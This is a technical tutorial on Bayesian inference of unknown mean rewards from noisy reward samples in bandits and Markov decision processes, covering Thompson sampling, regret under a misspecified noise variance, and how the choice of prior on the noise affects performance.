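# Bayesian inference of unknown rewards from noisy reward samples in reinforcement learning

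## What the agent sees and what it has to infer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward function determines the rewards for each action in each situation. Most Bayesian work in which the agent learns a model of its environment assumes this function is known and treats only the environment's dynamics as uncertain. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) explain in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that this is because dynamics are often hard to model in advance, whereas designers can usually set the reward from their knowledge of the domain.

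Sometimes the agent isn't given the reward function and sees only noisy samples of it, so it has to infer the function from the rewards it receives. A Bayesian agent does this by keeping a probability distribution over candidate reward functions and updating it as rewards come in.

### Bandits, decision processes and two meanings of "reward"

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, and pulls one at a time. Each arm pays out at random, independently of earlier payouts, and nothing the gambler does changes the machines. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a website choosing among banner ads. Each ad is an arm, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not.

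A Markov decision process adds a state that the agent's actions can change. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a probability distribution for the starting state and, for every pair of state s and action a, one distribution over the next state and another over the reward. "Markov" means that both distributions depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use an online shop as their running example. The state includes the contents of the customer's cart and the customer's willingness to keep shopping, the action is the product the shop suggests, and each suggestion may change the state in which the shop makes the next one. If each visit consists of a single suggestion and the shop has no information about the customer, the problem is a bandit again.

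In both settings, "reward" has two meanings. The reward sample, r, is the number the agent receives after an action. The mean reward, r̄(s,a), is the expected value of that number for action a in state s. For example, an ad with a click rate of 0.6 has a mean reward of 0.6, but each reward sample is either 0 or 1. The agent has to infer the means from the samples it sees, because the expected total reward of any policy depends on the reward distributions only through their means.

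### The additive noise model

Ho, Singh and Guo (2026), in *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, connect the two by treating each sample as the mean reward plus a random disturbance:

r = r̄(s,a) + σW

The agent has to infer the unknown mean reward r̄(s,a). W is a random variable with mean zero and a standardised spread. Its distribution is the noise shape, which could be a standard Gaussian or something with heavier tails. The factor σ is the noise scale, which stretches or shrinks that shape.

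The two conventions on W fix its mean and spread so that the agent can infer the mean reward and σ from samples. If W had a mean of 0.5 and the agent didn't know this beforehand, no number of samples could distinguish that offset from a mean reward higher by 0.5σ. If the spread of W were not fixed, doubling W and halving σ would produce exactly the same rewards.

Papers in this area often assume a "known noise distribution", and the phrase is easy to misread. It usually means that the shape is known while the scale may not be. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, state the assumption in just those words and then make the scale a function of an unknown parameter, which the agent infers along with everything else. Other models do fix the scale. Russo and colleagues describe a commuter who learns average travel times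 on a road network, where the spread of each day's time around its average is a number she already knows. (Their noise multiplies the travel time, but taking logarithms turns it into the additive kind.)

Even the shape of the reward distribution is often assumed for convenience. *Ballad* (2026), a bandit method for routing automated heuristic discovery among language models, assigns each arm Gaussian rewards with an unknown mean and an unknown variance. Its rewards are clipped at zero, so they can't be exactly Gaussian, and the paper describes the Gaussian as a working approximation that keeps the updates simple.

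The additive model also doesn't cover some familiar cases, such as a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. If the click rate is 0.6, the noise in a single reward is either +0.4 or −0.6. If the click rate is 0.9, the noise is either +0.1 or −0.9. The noise distribution changes with the mean, so no single W fits. Such rewards need their own likelihood, but the rule for learning from them is the same.

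### Bayes' rule for the mean and the noise together

Write θ for the parameters that determine the mean rewards. In the smallest case θ is just a list with one mean per arm. The agent starts with a prior, its belief about θ and σ before any data. The likelihood is the probability, or probability density, of the observed rewards for given values of θ and σ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to obtain the posterior, the belief after the data:

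p(θ, σ | data) ∝ p(θ) p(σ) × ∏ₜ p(rₜ | θ, σ, sₜ, aₜ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. Under the additive model each factor of the product is

p(r | θ, σ, s, a) = (1/σ) f((r − r̄(s,a)) / σ)

where f is the density of W and r̄(s,a) is the mean reward that the candidate θ implies. The expression subtracts the proposed mean from the sample, measures the remainder in units of the proposed noise scale, and looks up how probable a remainder of that size is. The factor 1/σ matters more than it seems to. Without it, a huge σ would make every remainder look small and would always win.

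A toy case with one arm and Gaussian noise illustrates the rule. Suppose the mean reward is either 2 or 0 and the noise scale is either 1 or 2, with a prior probability of one quarter for each combination. The agent receives a reward of 3, then 1.

| Mean reward | Noise scale | Likelihood of r = 3 | Likelihood of r = 1 | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.574 |
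| 2 | 2 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.304 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.242 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.176 | 0.112 |

After the first reward, the probability of the higher mean is 0.86 and that of the smaller noise scale is 0.51. The second reward lies exactly halfway between the two candidate means, so for any given noise scale it is equally likely under both. It is more likely under the smaller noise scale, whose probability rises to 0.58. This raises the probability of the higher mean to 0.88, because a mean of 0 is unlikely to produce the first reward of 3 unless the noise is large. The mean and the noise scale were independent in the prior but are dependent in the posterior, so the agent needs a joint distribution over both and can't simply estimate one after the other.

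The likelihood is a product over samples because each reward is independent of the others given the state and action. The agent can use this likelihood even when it chooses actions based on earlier rewards. The probability of a whole history is a product of factors for the starting state, the agent's choices, the rewards and the state transitions. If the transition probabilities are known or learned separately, only the reward factors contain θ and σ, and the others cancel when the posterior is normalised. So if the agent pulls an arm because it gave a high reward earlier, that choice adds no evidence about the arm beyond the earlier reward.

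Multiplying the likelihoods of individual samples is not valid when several samples share noise. In Russo and colleagues' commuter example, the weather slows every road on the same day. In their simulations, an agent that treated the delays as independent did substantially worse than one that modelled the common cause.

### Long-run value

In a bandit, the best action is the one with the highest mean reward. In a Markov decision process it may not be, since an action with a poor reward can lead to a good state. The quantity that ranks actions correctly is the optimal action value, Q*(s,a): the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

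Q*(s,a) = r̄(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and p(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching each. In words, the value of an action is its mean reward plus the expected value of the best action in the state that follows. (Many authors multiply the second term by a discount factor below one, so that later rewards count for less.)

Ho and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. It has one ordinary state and one goal state, where the episode ends and the value is 0. In the ordinary state the agent can leave for the goal or stay, and each action has a reward of −1. Leaving is worth −1 + 0 = −1. Staying is worth −1 plus the value of the best action in the same state. The best action can't be staying, because the value of staying would then equal itself minus one. It must therefore be leaving, so staying is worth −1 + (−1) = −2.

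The two actions have the same mean reward but different values. If the agent stays and receives −0.8, that number is a noisy sample of the mean reward, −1, not of the value, −2. Ho and colleagues see this as the main difficulty in moving from bandits to decision processes, since in a bandit the agent observes noisy samples of the quantity it cares about. By the equation, subtracting the expected best next value from Q* gives the mean reward: −2 − (−1) = −1. So θ may describe the mean rewards directly, or it may describe Q* and imply the mean rewards through the equation.

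### Acting on the posterior

Posterior sampling is one way to choose actions using the posterior. The agent draws a single set of parameters from the posterior, acts as if they were true, adds the new rewards to its data, and draws again. In bandit problems this method is called Thompson sampling, after Thompson, who proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials. In a decision process, the agent computes the best policy for the parameters it has drawn and typically follows it for a whole episode before drawing again. In both cases, the probability that the agent chooses an action or policy equals the posterior probability that it is the best one.

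The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost relative to always acting optimally. For one pull of a bandit arm, Russo and colleagues define it as the mean reward of the best arm minus the mean reward of the arm the agent chose. If the arms have means of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, pulling the third has a regret of 0.2, whatever reward the agent receives. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use realised rewards and then take the expectation, which gives the same figure on average. In a decision process, regret compares total rewards over an episode.

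Russo and colleagues simulated this three-armed bandit ten thousand times, with rewards of 0 or 1 and uniform priors. They compared Thompson sampling with a greedy agent that always pulls the arm with the highest estimated mean. The greedy agent can get stuck on the worst arm. Two early successes raise that arm's estimate above 0.5, which is the estimate for any untried arm, and with further pulls it settles near 0.7, still above 0.5. Average regret per pull fell towards zero under Thompson sampling but not under the greedy agent.

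### Two kinds of uncertainty

Thompson sampling draws a plausible mean reward, and Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of thinking it draws a plausible observation. Another of their examples shows why the distinction matters. An agent has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm five times, with 2 successes. The standard deviation of its belief about an arm's mean is about 0.015 for the first arm and about 0.17 for the third. Thompson sampling picks the three arms with probabilities of roughly 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so it explores only the third arm, which might still prove best.

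The first arm's next payout still has a standard deviation of 0.49, about the same as before the thousand pulls and as it will be after a million. An agent that sampled plausible payouts instead of plausible means, and broke ties at random, would keep choosing the second arm over the first in 40% of comparisons, no matter how many pulls it made, even though it has already learned that the second arm is worse.

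For the additive model, with W scaled to have variance one, the two kinds of uncertainty simply add:

variance of the next reward = variance of the belief about r̄(s,a) + expected value of σ²

More samples of the same action shrink the first term towards zero, but they don't reduce the noise in a single reward. If σ is unknown, the agent can also use these samples to estimate it, so the second term settles at the true σ². Statisticians often call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric, and only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to explore.

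### Three kinds of data

Noisy samples are the general case, with a limiting case on either side. When σ is zero, every reward the agent receives equals the mean reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent receives no rewards and infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

| Data | What the agent observes | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy reward samples | States, actions and r = r̄(s,a) + σW | The mean rewards and, unless given, the noise scale σ |
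| Exact rewards | States, actions and r̄(s,a) for each pair it has tried | The mean rewards of the pairs it has not tried |
| No rewards | States and the actions a demonstrator chose in them | All mean rewards and, unless given, how reliably the demonstrator chooses higher-valued actions |

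## One unknown mean with noise of known size

The smallest inference problem has one arm, Gaussian noise and a noise scale that the agent knows. The only unknown is the arm's mean reward. With no states and a single action, r̄(s,a) shortens to r̄. (The bar marks the true mean, not the average of the samples, which is A below.)

The agent's prior for r̄ is N(m₀, τ²), a Gaussian with mean m₀ and variance τ². The noise shape is a standard Gaussian, so for a given r̄ the samples follow N(r̄, σ²).

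### Precisions add

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the density of each sample. A Gaussian density is the exponential of a negative squared distance, so multiplying densities amounts to adding squared distances. After n samples, the logarithm of the posterior is

−(r̄ − m₀)² / (2τ²) − Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² / (2σ²) + constant

Expanding the squares and collecting the terms that contain r̄ gives

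−½ (1/τ² + n/σ²) r̄² + (m₀/τ² + nA/σ²) r̄ + constant

The log density of a Gaussian with mean m and variance v has the same form, with −1/(2v) in front of r̄² and m/v in front of r̄. So the posterior is Gaussian too, and matching the coefficients gives its variance and mean:

1/v = 1/τ² + n/σ²

m = v × (m₀/τ² + nA/σ²)

Precision is the reciprocal of variance. The posterior precision is the prior precision plus 1/σ² for each sample. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the sample average, each weighted by its precision.

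Suppose the prior is N(0, 4), the noise variance is 2.5, and the agent receives the rewards 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The prior precision is 0.25 and each sample adds 0.4.

| Reward received | Posterior precision | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 1.30 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.78 | 0.44 |

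The samples average 2, and the prior pulls the posterior mean down to 1.78. The order of the rewards does not affect the last row, because the formulas depend on the rewards only through their number and average.

The prior has the same effect as σ²/τ² additional samples, all equal to m₀. Here that is 2.5/4, or 0.625 of a sample with the value 0, so the posterior mean is the total reward of 10 divided by 5.625.

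The posterior variance depends on the number of rewards, not their values. Five rewards of 2 would have produced the same posterior as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. This is reasonable if the agent knows the noise scale, since it then has nothing to learn from the spread of the samples. But an agent with the wrong noise scale will never discover the error from this posterior. To correct it, the agent has to treat the scale as unknown and infer it along with the mean.

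### The same data with the wrong noise variance

The five samples have a sample variance of 2.5, so the assumed noise variance fits them well. Changing it by a factor of ten in either direction gives quite different posteriors:

| Assumed noise variance | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Weight of the prior, in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.98 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 2.5 | 1.78 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
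| 25 | 0.89 | 2.22 | 6.25 |

An agent that assumes a noise variance of 25 gives the prior more weight than the data. It needs 50 samples to become as certain as an agent with the right variance is after five. An agent that assumes 0.25 is as certain after five samples as it should be after 50. Its posterior stays narrow even though the rewards 0 and 4 each lie four of its assumed standard deviations from its posterior mean.

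Neither error would matter in the long run if the agent kept receiving samples whatever its estimate was. As n grows, the posterior mean approaches the sample average whatever noise variance the agent assumes, and the sample average approaches the true mean. A bandit agent doesn't have this guarantee, because it chooses which arm to sample and may stop sampling an arm whose estimate is too low.

Suppose the agent also knows that a second arm has a mean reward of exactly 3. Under Thompson sampling, the probability that it pulls the uncertain arm equals the posterior probability that this arm's mean exceeds 3. That probability is 0.033 with the right variance, 0.078 with a variance of 25, and about 0.000002 with a variance of 0.25. On average, the agent with the right variance will try the arm again after about 30 rounds, the overcautious agent (variance 25) after about 13, and the overconfident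 agent (variance 0.25) after about half a million.

The overconfident agent may well be wrong about the arm. If the arm's true mean is 3.2 and the noise variance is 2.5, five samples will average 2 or less about 4.5% of the time. When that happens, the agent loses 0.2 per round for as long as it avoids the arm. So overestimating the noise slows learning, while underestimating it can make the agent stop exploring before it has found the best arm.

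### Gaussian Thompson sampling with two arms

With several arms, the agent keeps a separate Gaussian belief about each mean and updates only the arm it pulls. Saha and Kveton (2023), in *Only Pay for What Is Uncertain*, set out the algorithm for arms with known noise variances, which may differ between arms. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw one number from each arm's posterior.
2. Pull the arm with the highest draw.
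3. Receive a reward from that arm.
4. Add 1/σ² to that arm's precision and recompute its posterior mean, using that arm's own σ².

Arm 1 is the arm with the five samples, and arm 2 is a new, untried arm with the same prior, N(0, 4), and noise variance, 2.5. The draws and rewards in this continuation are made up, but the beliefs follow from the formulas.

| Round | Belief about arm 1 | Belief about arm 2 | Chance of pulling arm 2 | Draws (arm 1, arm 2) | Result |
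|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | N(1.78, 0.44) | N(0, 4) | 0.20 | 1.4, 0.9 | Arm 1 pays 2.5 |
| 7 | N(1.89, 0.38) | N(0, 4) | 0.18 | 1.7, 2.6 | Arm 2 pays 4 |
| 8 | N(1.89, 0.38) | N(2.46, 1.54) | 0.66 | 2.1, 3.0 | Arm 2 pays 1 |
| 9 | N(1.89, 0.38) | N(1.90, 0.95) | 0.51 | | |

The agent pulls arm 2 when arm 2's draw is larger than arm 1's. Arm 2's draw minus arm 1's is Gaussian, its mean is the difference between the posterior means, and its variance is the sum of the posterior variances. In round 6 the mean is −1.78 and the variance is 4.44, so the agent pulls arm 2 with probability 0.20. A greedy agent would not have pulled arm 2 in round 7, since that arm's posterior mean was still 0.

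By round 9 the two posterior means are almost equal, but the posterior for arm 2 is much wider. If arm 2 is worse, further pulls will narrow its posterior around a lower value, and the agent will choose arm 2 less often.

If the prior and the noise variances are correct, Saha and Kveton's bound on the expected regret over n rounds grows roughly as the square root of n. The bound shrinks towards zero as the noise variances do. It also shrinks towards zero as the prior variances do, because an agent whose prior already fixes the means has nothing to explore.

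Simple versions of the algorithm often set the noise variance to 1. *Fast Online Learning with Gaussian Prior-Driven Hierarchical Unimodal Thompson Sampling* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which each draw comes from a Gaussian centred on the arm's average reward, with variance 1/(N + 1) after N pulls. Fixing the noise variance at 1 makes the choice of units matter. One of the paper's motivating examples is choosing among risky assets whose returns have a standard deviation of about 0.01. Unless the designer rescales these returns, a noise variance of 1 is ten thousand times too large.

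### What a wrong variance costs over many rounds

Saha and Kveton describe overestimating the noise as typically safe, though it slows learning. They warn that underestimating it may lead to linear regret, meaning the agent keeps losing a constant amount per round. A newer paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), gives the exact growth rates of regret for two arms. Its analysis covers Thompson sampling with Gaussian rewards, a flat prior on the means and a "working reward variance" that needn't equal the true one.

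Let ρ be the working variance divided by the true variance σ², let Δ be the gap between the two mean rewards, and let T be the number of rounds. As T grows:

- if ρ is below 1, expected regret grows like T to the power 1 − ρ (more exactly, log regret divided by log T tends to 1 − ρ);
- if ρ is 1 or more, expected regret divided by ln T tends to 2ρσ²/Δ.

Regret therefore grows as a power of T when the working variance is below the true variance, while raising the working variance above the true one only scales up a regret that stays logarithmic in T. If the true variance in the five-sample example is 2.5, assuming 25 means ρ = 10 and about ten times the regret of the right value. Assuming 0.25 means ρ = 0.1, so regret grows like T^0.9, and ten times as many rounds bring about eight times as much regret. Growth is still slower than linear for any fixed working variance above zero, so Saha and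 Kveton's warning is slightly too strong in this setting, though the difference hardly matters when ρ is small enough.

The threshold is at ρ = 1 because of runs in which the best arm gives low rewards in its first few pulls and the agent then rarely returns to it. Fan and Glynn (2021) had already shown in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that large regret most likely arises this way. A rough calculation based on their argument gives the exponent.

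Suppose the best arm's first n rewards average a distance d below the other arm's mean, with d large compared with Δ. The probability p of such a start is about exp(−nd²/(2σ²)). The agent's posterior for the best arm has variance ρσ²/n, so in each later round the arm's draw exceeds the other arm's mean with probability about exp(−nd²/(2ρσ²)), or p^(1/ρ). The agent therefore does not pull the arm again for about (1/p)^(1/ρ) rounds.

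With the correct variance, a bad start that happens one time in a thousand leads to about a thousand lost rounds. Rare and common bad starts then contribute about equally to expected regret, which grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. With half the correct variance, the same start leads to about a million lost rounds, and the rarest starts account for most of the expected regret. With twice the correct variance, it leads to about 32 lost rounds.

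Fan and Glynn prove the corresponding result for the number of times the agent pulls the worse arm. On a logarithmic scale, the probability that this number exceeds x falls like x^(−ρ). Their proof is for KL-UCB, an algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound on its mean, and they state that the result also holds for Thompson sampling with Gaussian priors. Even with the right variance, where ρ = 1, the probability falls only like 1/x, so very large losses are not that rare. Overestimating the noise makes them rarer, a benefit that average regret only partly reflects.

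Using the right variance also doesn't protect an agent whose samples aren't independent. Fan and Glynn analyse KL-UCB on arms where part of each reward's deviation from the mean carries over to the next reward. If half of it carries over, the exponent is no better than −1/3, even when the agent uses the correct variance for a single reward. By this measure, the correlation is at least as harmful as assuming a third of the true variance when the samples are independent.

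#### How far the threshold result reaches

The theorem is about the limit of many rounds, but simulations show the same asymmetry over shorter runs. Guo, Xu and colleagues simulated 5,000 rounds with a gap of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 3. Regret rose far more steeply when the working variance was below its best value than above it. Regret also varied much more between runs when the working variance was too low. For the same number of runs, the standard error of the regret estimate was about eight times as large at the smallest working variance as at the best one.

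This matters to a designer who has to choose the working variance from a small amount of earlier data. The usual approach is to fit one simulator to that data and pick the setting that does best in it. Guo, Xu and colleagues instead use the original fit to generate artificial data sets, fit many simulators to them, and average each setting's performance over those simulators. With 25 earlier pulls, their method tended to choose larger working variances and had lower average regret. The variance of Thompson sampling's regret across trials fell from 869 to 363.

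The threshold disappears when the gap is small relative to the number of rounds T. In *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime*, Fan and Glynn (2021) let the gap shrink in proportion to 1/√T. The agent then never collects enough data to identify the best arm with confidence, and its regret changes only gradually as the assumed variance moves away from the true variance. So assuming a slightly low variance is mainly dangerous when the agent runs long enough that it should have settled on the best arm.

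Overestimating the noise is not always safe either. *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) studies bandits whose arms' mean rewards depend on shared parameters and whose available arms change between rounds. The agent assumes a noise variance and a prior variance of 1. In the paper's examples, a mismatch in either can cause linear regret for exponentially many rounds, even when the true noise is smaller than assumed. There is no such result for independent arms, and some algorithms deliberately draw from a distribution wider than the posterior. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists a version with inflated variance alongside the ordinary one.

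### Why the highest sample need not be the best choice

Noise scales matter differently when they vary between arms and the agent has to choose an arm using only the samples it already has. Suppose two arms have the same N(0, 1) prior. The noisy arm, with noise variance 9, has given a reward of 3, and the precise arm, with noise variance 0.25, has given a reward of 1.

With a prior mean of 0 and one sample, the posterior mean is the sample multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). This factor is 1/10 for the noisy arm and 1/1.25 for the precise one. The posterior means are 0.3 and 0.8, so the precise arm is the better choice even though its sample is lower. The noisy arm would have needed a sample above 8 to have the higher posterior mean.

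This choice is best for a single round. The posterior variances are 0.9 and 0.2, so the probability that the noisy arm has the higher mean is about 0.32. An agent with many rounds left therefore has reason to try that arm again, and Thompson sampling would choose it about a third of the time.

The posterior mean moves each sample towards the prior mean, whether the sample is above or below it. This is different from subtracting a penalty for noise. If the rewards had been −3 from the noisy arm and −1 from the precise one, the posterior means would be −0.3 and −0.8, and the noisy arm would be the better choice despite having the lower sample. A penalty would have lowered the noisy arm's estimate below −3.

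Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, study how badly simple rules can do at this kind of choice. There are n boxes, each with a hidden non-negative reward drawn independently from the same distribution. For each box, the agent sees one estimate, equal to the reward plus Gaussian noise whose standard deviation it knows, and it may open only one box. If it knew the reward distribution, it would compute the posterior expected reward for every box and open the one with the highest. But it doesn't know the distribution, so it has no prior for this calculation.

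The naive rule is to open the box with the highest estimate. This is optimal when every box has the same amount of Gaussian noise, because a higher estimate then always means a higher posterior expectation. With non-Gaussian noise, a higher estimate can mean a lower expected reward. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues give an example outside the box setting, in which the reward is −1 or +1 and the noise is −10 or +10, all equally likely. An estimate of 9 means the reward is −1, while an estimate of −9 means it is +1.

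With unequal noise, the naive rule can fail almost completely. Their Theorem 3 shows that for every reward distribution and any number of boxes n ≥ 46, there are noise levels for which the naive rule earns at most 8 × (average reward of a box) / (expected highest reward among the n boxes) times what the optimal rule earns. In their construction, about 6 ln n boxes have enormous noise and the rest have none. A noisy box almost certainly has the highest estimate, so the naive rule opens it, even though that estimate gives almost no information about the reward inside.

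In the most extreme case, each box contains n with probability 1/n and nothing otherwise. With 1,000 boxes, about 41 are noisy and the other 959 show their contents exactly. An agent that ignores the noisy boxes finds a prize of 1,000 more than 60% of the time, so it earns over 600 on average. The naive rule earns at most 4. The optimal rule's advantage in this example grows in proportion to n.

Bax and colleagues had earlier proposed subtracting a multiple of the noise's standard deviation from each estimate. Theorem 4 shows that this can fail too, even if the agent chooses the multiple after seeing all the estimates and noise levels. The theorem covers distributions with a monotone hazard rate, a well-behaved class that includes the exponential. For the exponential, the optimal rule's advantage over any such penalty grows at least like ln n. This result matters less in practice than the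 one about the naive rule, because one step of its proof uses n of at least e⁶⁰⁶, far more boxes than any real problem has.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues propose a rule that requires only the order of the noise levels, not their exact values or a prior. The agent picks a random fraction between 0 and 1, keeps that fraction of the boxes with the least noise, and opens the one with the highest estimate among them. If a share c of the boxes has small enough noise, the agent receives at least c²/20 of the expected highest reward. This is only 1/80 for c = ½, but the guarantee holds for every distribution of non-negative rewards.

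## Noise of unknown size

If the agent treats both the mean and the noise variance σ² as unknown, it can use the spread of the samples to learn about σ². It then needs a prior for σ², which can determine whether Thompson sampling works well in the long run.

### A joint belief about the mean and the variance

The usual prior for one arm has two parts:

σ² ~ inverse-gamma(a₀, b₀)

r̄ given σ² ~ N(m₀, σ²/κ₀)

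The inverse-gamma density is proportional to (σ²)^(−a₀−1) × exp(−b₀/σ²). Its mean is b₀/(a₀ − 1) if a₀ is above 1, and for a given mean, a larger a₀ makes the density narrower. The weight of the prior mean, measured in samples, is κ₀; in the known-variance case it was σ²/τ². The two parts together form a normal-inverse-gamma prior.

Let S be the sum of the n samples' squared deviations from their average A. The squared distances from any candidate mean r̄ then add up to S + n(r̄ − A)², so the likelihood is proportional to

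(σ²)^(−n/2) × exp(−[S + n(r̄ − A)²] / (2σ²))

The prior contributes another squared distance, κ₀(r̄ − m₀)². The two squares in r̄ combine into one, plus a remainder that doesn't contain r̄:

κ₀(r̄ − m₀)² + n(r̄ − A)² = (κ₀ + n)(r̄ − m)² + κ₀n(A − m₀)²/(κ₀ + n)

The posterior is therefore normal-inverse-gamma as well, with

- κ = κ₀ + n
- m = (κ₀m₀ + nA)/κ
- a = a₀ + n/2
- b = b₀ + S/2 + κ₀n(A − m₀)²/(2κ)

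Take the samples 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 again, with m₀ = 0 and κ₀ = 0.625, the same prior weight as before. Let a₀ = 2 and b₀ = 2.5, so that the expected noise variance is 2.5. The posterior mean of r̄ is 1.78, as it was with a known variance. With S = 10, b is 8.61 and a is 4.5, so the expected noise variance becomes 8.61/3.5, or 2.46. The posterior variance of r̄ is 0.44, almost the same as before.

After five rewards of 2, the posterior mean is still 1.78, but S is 0, the expected noise variance falls to 1.03, and the posterior variance of r̄ falls to 0.18.

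The last term of b grows with the distance between the sample average and the prior mean, so the agent partly mistakes error in the prior mean for noise. If m₀ were −8 instead of 0, the five original samples would give an expected noise variance of about 10, four times their sample variance. The prior standard deviation of r̄ is proportional to σ, so a larger σ makes a sample average far from m₀ less surprising. A designer who is unsure of the prior mean should therefore make κ₀ small.

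### Student-t beliefs about the mean

To choose an arm, the agent needs only its belief about r̄. It obtains this by integrating the joint posterior over every possible σ²:

∫ (σ²)^(−a−3/2) × exp(−[b + κ(r̄ − m)²/2] / σ²) dσ² ∝ [1 + κ(r̄ − m)²/(2b)]^(−a−1/2)

The right-hand side is a Student-t density with centre m, 2a degrees of freedom and squared scale b/(aκ). A Student-t distribution looks like a Gaussian with heavier tails, which get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease. Here it is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, one for each noise variance the agent considers possible. The agent's belief about the mean has heavy tails even though the noise is Gaussian.

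An agent with no information about the arm might use a prior that is flat in r̄ and proportional to (σ²)^(−1−α) in the variance, where the number α sets how strongly the prior favours small variances. This is the limiting case in which κ₀ and b₀ are zero. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, work with this family. The posterior for r̄ is a Student-t centred on A, with

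degrees of freedom = n + 2α − 1

squared scale = S / (n(n + 2α − 1))

Four members of the family have names. For the samples 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, they give these beliefs:

| Prior | α | Degrees of freedom | Squared scale | Probability that r̄ > 3 | Probability that r̄ > 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in σ² | −1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| Uniform in σ | −1/2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.017 |
| Reference | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
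| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.003 |

With a flat prior on r̄ and a known noise variance of 2.5, the two probabilities would be 0.08 and 0.00001. The choice of prior makes a moderate difference near the sample average and a large one far from it.

Statisticians designed the Jeffreys and reference priors as defaults for people without prior information. In this model, neither prior depends on how one writes the parameters, whereas a prior that is uniform in σ is not uniform in σ² or 1/σ. This independence seems to favour the Jeffreys and reference priors for an agent that knows nothing.

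### How an agent becomes falsely certain

For Thompson sampling, though, the default priors turn out to be the risky ones. Honda and Takemura compare each prior with a lower bound on regret that Burnetas and Katehakis proved in 1996. If an arm's mean is Δ below the best one and its noise variance is σ², no reasonable algorithm can keep that arm's share of the expected regret below

2Δ / ln(1 + Δ²/σ²) × ln T

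over a large number of rounds T. With known variances the factor in front of ln T would be 2σ²/Δ. For a gap of 1 and a noise variance of 2.5, not knowing the variance raises the factor from 5 to 5.9. For a noise variance of 0.25 it rises from 0.5 to 1.24. The extra cost arises because low rewards now have another explanation: the arm might be as good as the best one but noisier than it looks. In proportion to the known-variance factor, this extra cost is larger when there is less noise.

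Honda and Takemura prove that Thompson sampling reaches the bound for every α below 0, which includes both uniform priors. It does not for α of 0 or more. The Jeffreys prior makes expected regret grow at least as fast as a power of T. For the reference prior, they prove that the factor in front of ln T stays above a positive constant even as the worse arm's noise shrinks to nothing and the lower bound goes to zero, so Thompson sampling misses the bound at least when the worse arm has little noise.

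This happens when, by chance, the best arm's first few rewards are both low and almost identical. The agent infers that the arm has hardly any noise, becomes nearly certain that its mean is low, and stops pulling it. Suppose a second arm is known to have a mean of 3, and the uncertain arm has given rewards of 1.9, 1.95, 2, 2.05 and 2.1. These rewards average 2, as in the earlier example, but S is 0.025 instead of 10.

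| Prior | Average wait until the agent pulls the arm again | Change in the wait if the samples lie ten times closer together |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in σ² | 800 rounds | 100 times longer |
| Uniform in σ | 13,000 rounds | 1,000 times longer |
| Reference | 215,000 rounds | 10,000 times longer |
| Jeffreys | 3.4 million rounds | 100,000 times longer |

If the true noise variance is 2.5, five samples lie this close together about once in 80,000 attempts. A cluster ten times tighter is 10,000 times rarer, regardless of the agent's prior. Expected regret depends on the probability of such a start multiplied by the length of the wait that follows.

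Under the uniform priors, the wait grows more slowly than the probability falls as clusters tighten, so very tight clusters contribute almost nothing to expected regret. Under the reference prior, the two changes cancel, so clusters at every scale contribute equally. Longer runs include more scales, which adds regret in proportion to ln T. Under the Jeffreys prior, each tenfold tightening contributes ten times as much as the one before, so the rarest clusters account for most of the expected regret.

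The threshold is α = 0 for any number of samples. With n samples, a tenfold tightening is 10^(n−1) times rarer and makes the wait 10^(n+2α−1) times longer. The ratio of the second factor to the first is 10^(2α), which doesn't depend on n. Extra initial pulls therefore help an agent with the Jeffreys prior but don't solve the problem. In Honda and Takemura's proof, regret grows at least like T^(1/n) if the agent begins with n pulls of the arm. This is the square root of T for the two initial pulls their algorithm uses, and T^(1/10) for ten.

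#### How much the threshold matters in practice

These results are about averages, and Honda and Takemura avoid calling the default priors bad. The agent does well in most runs, but the expected regret is large because there is a small chance of an enormous loss. A designer who will run the algorithm once may reasonably accept that risk, but one who runs it for millions of users probably shouldn't, since some of those runs will start badly.

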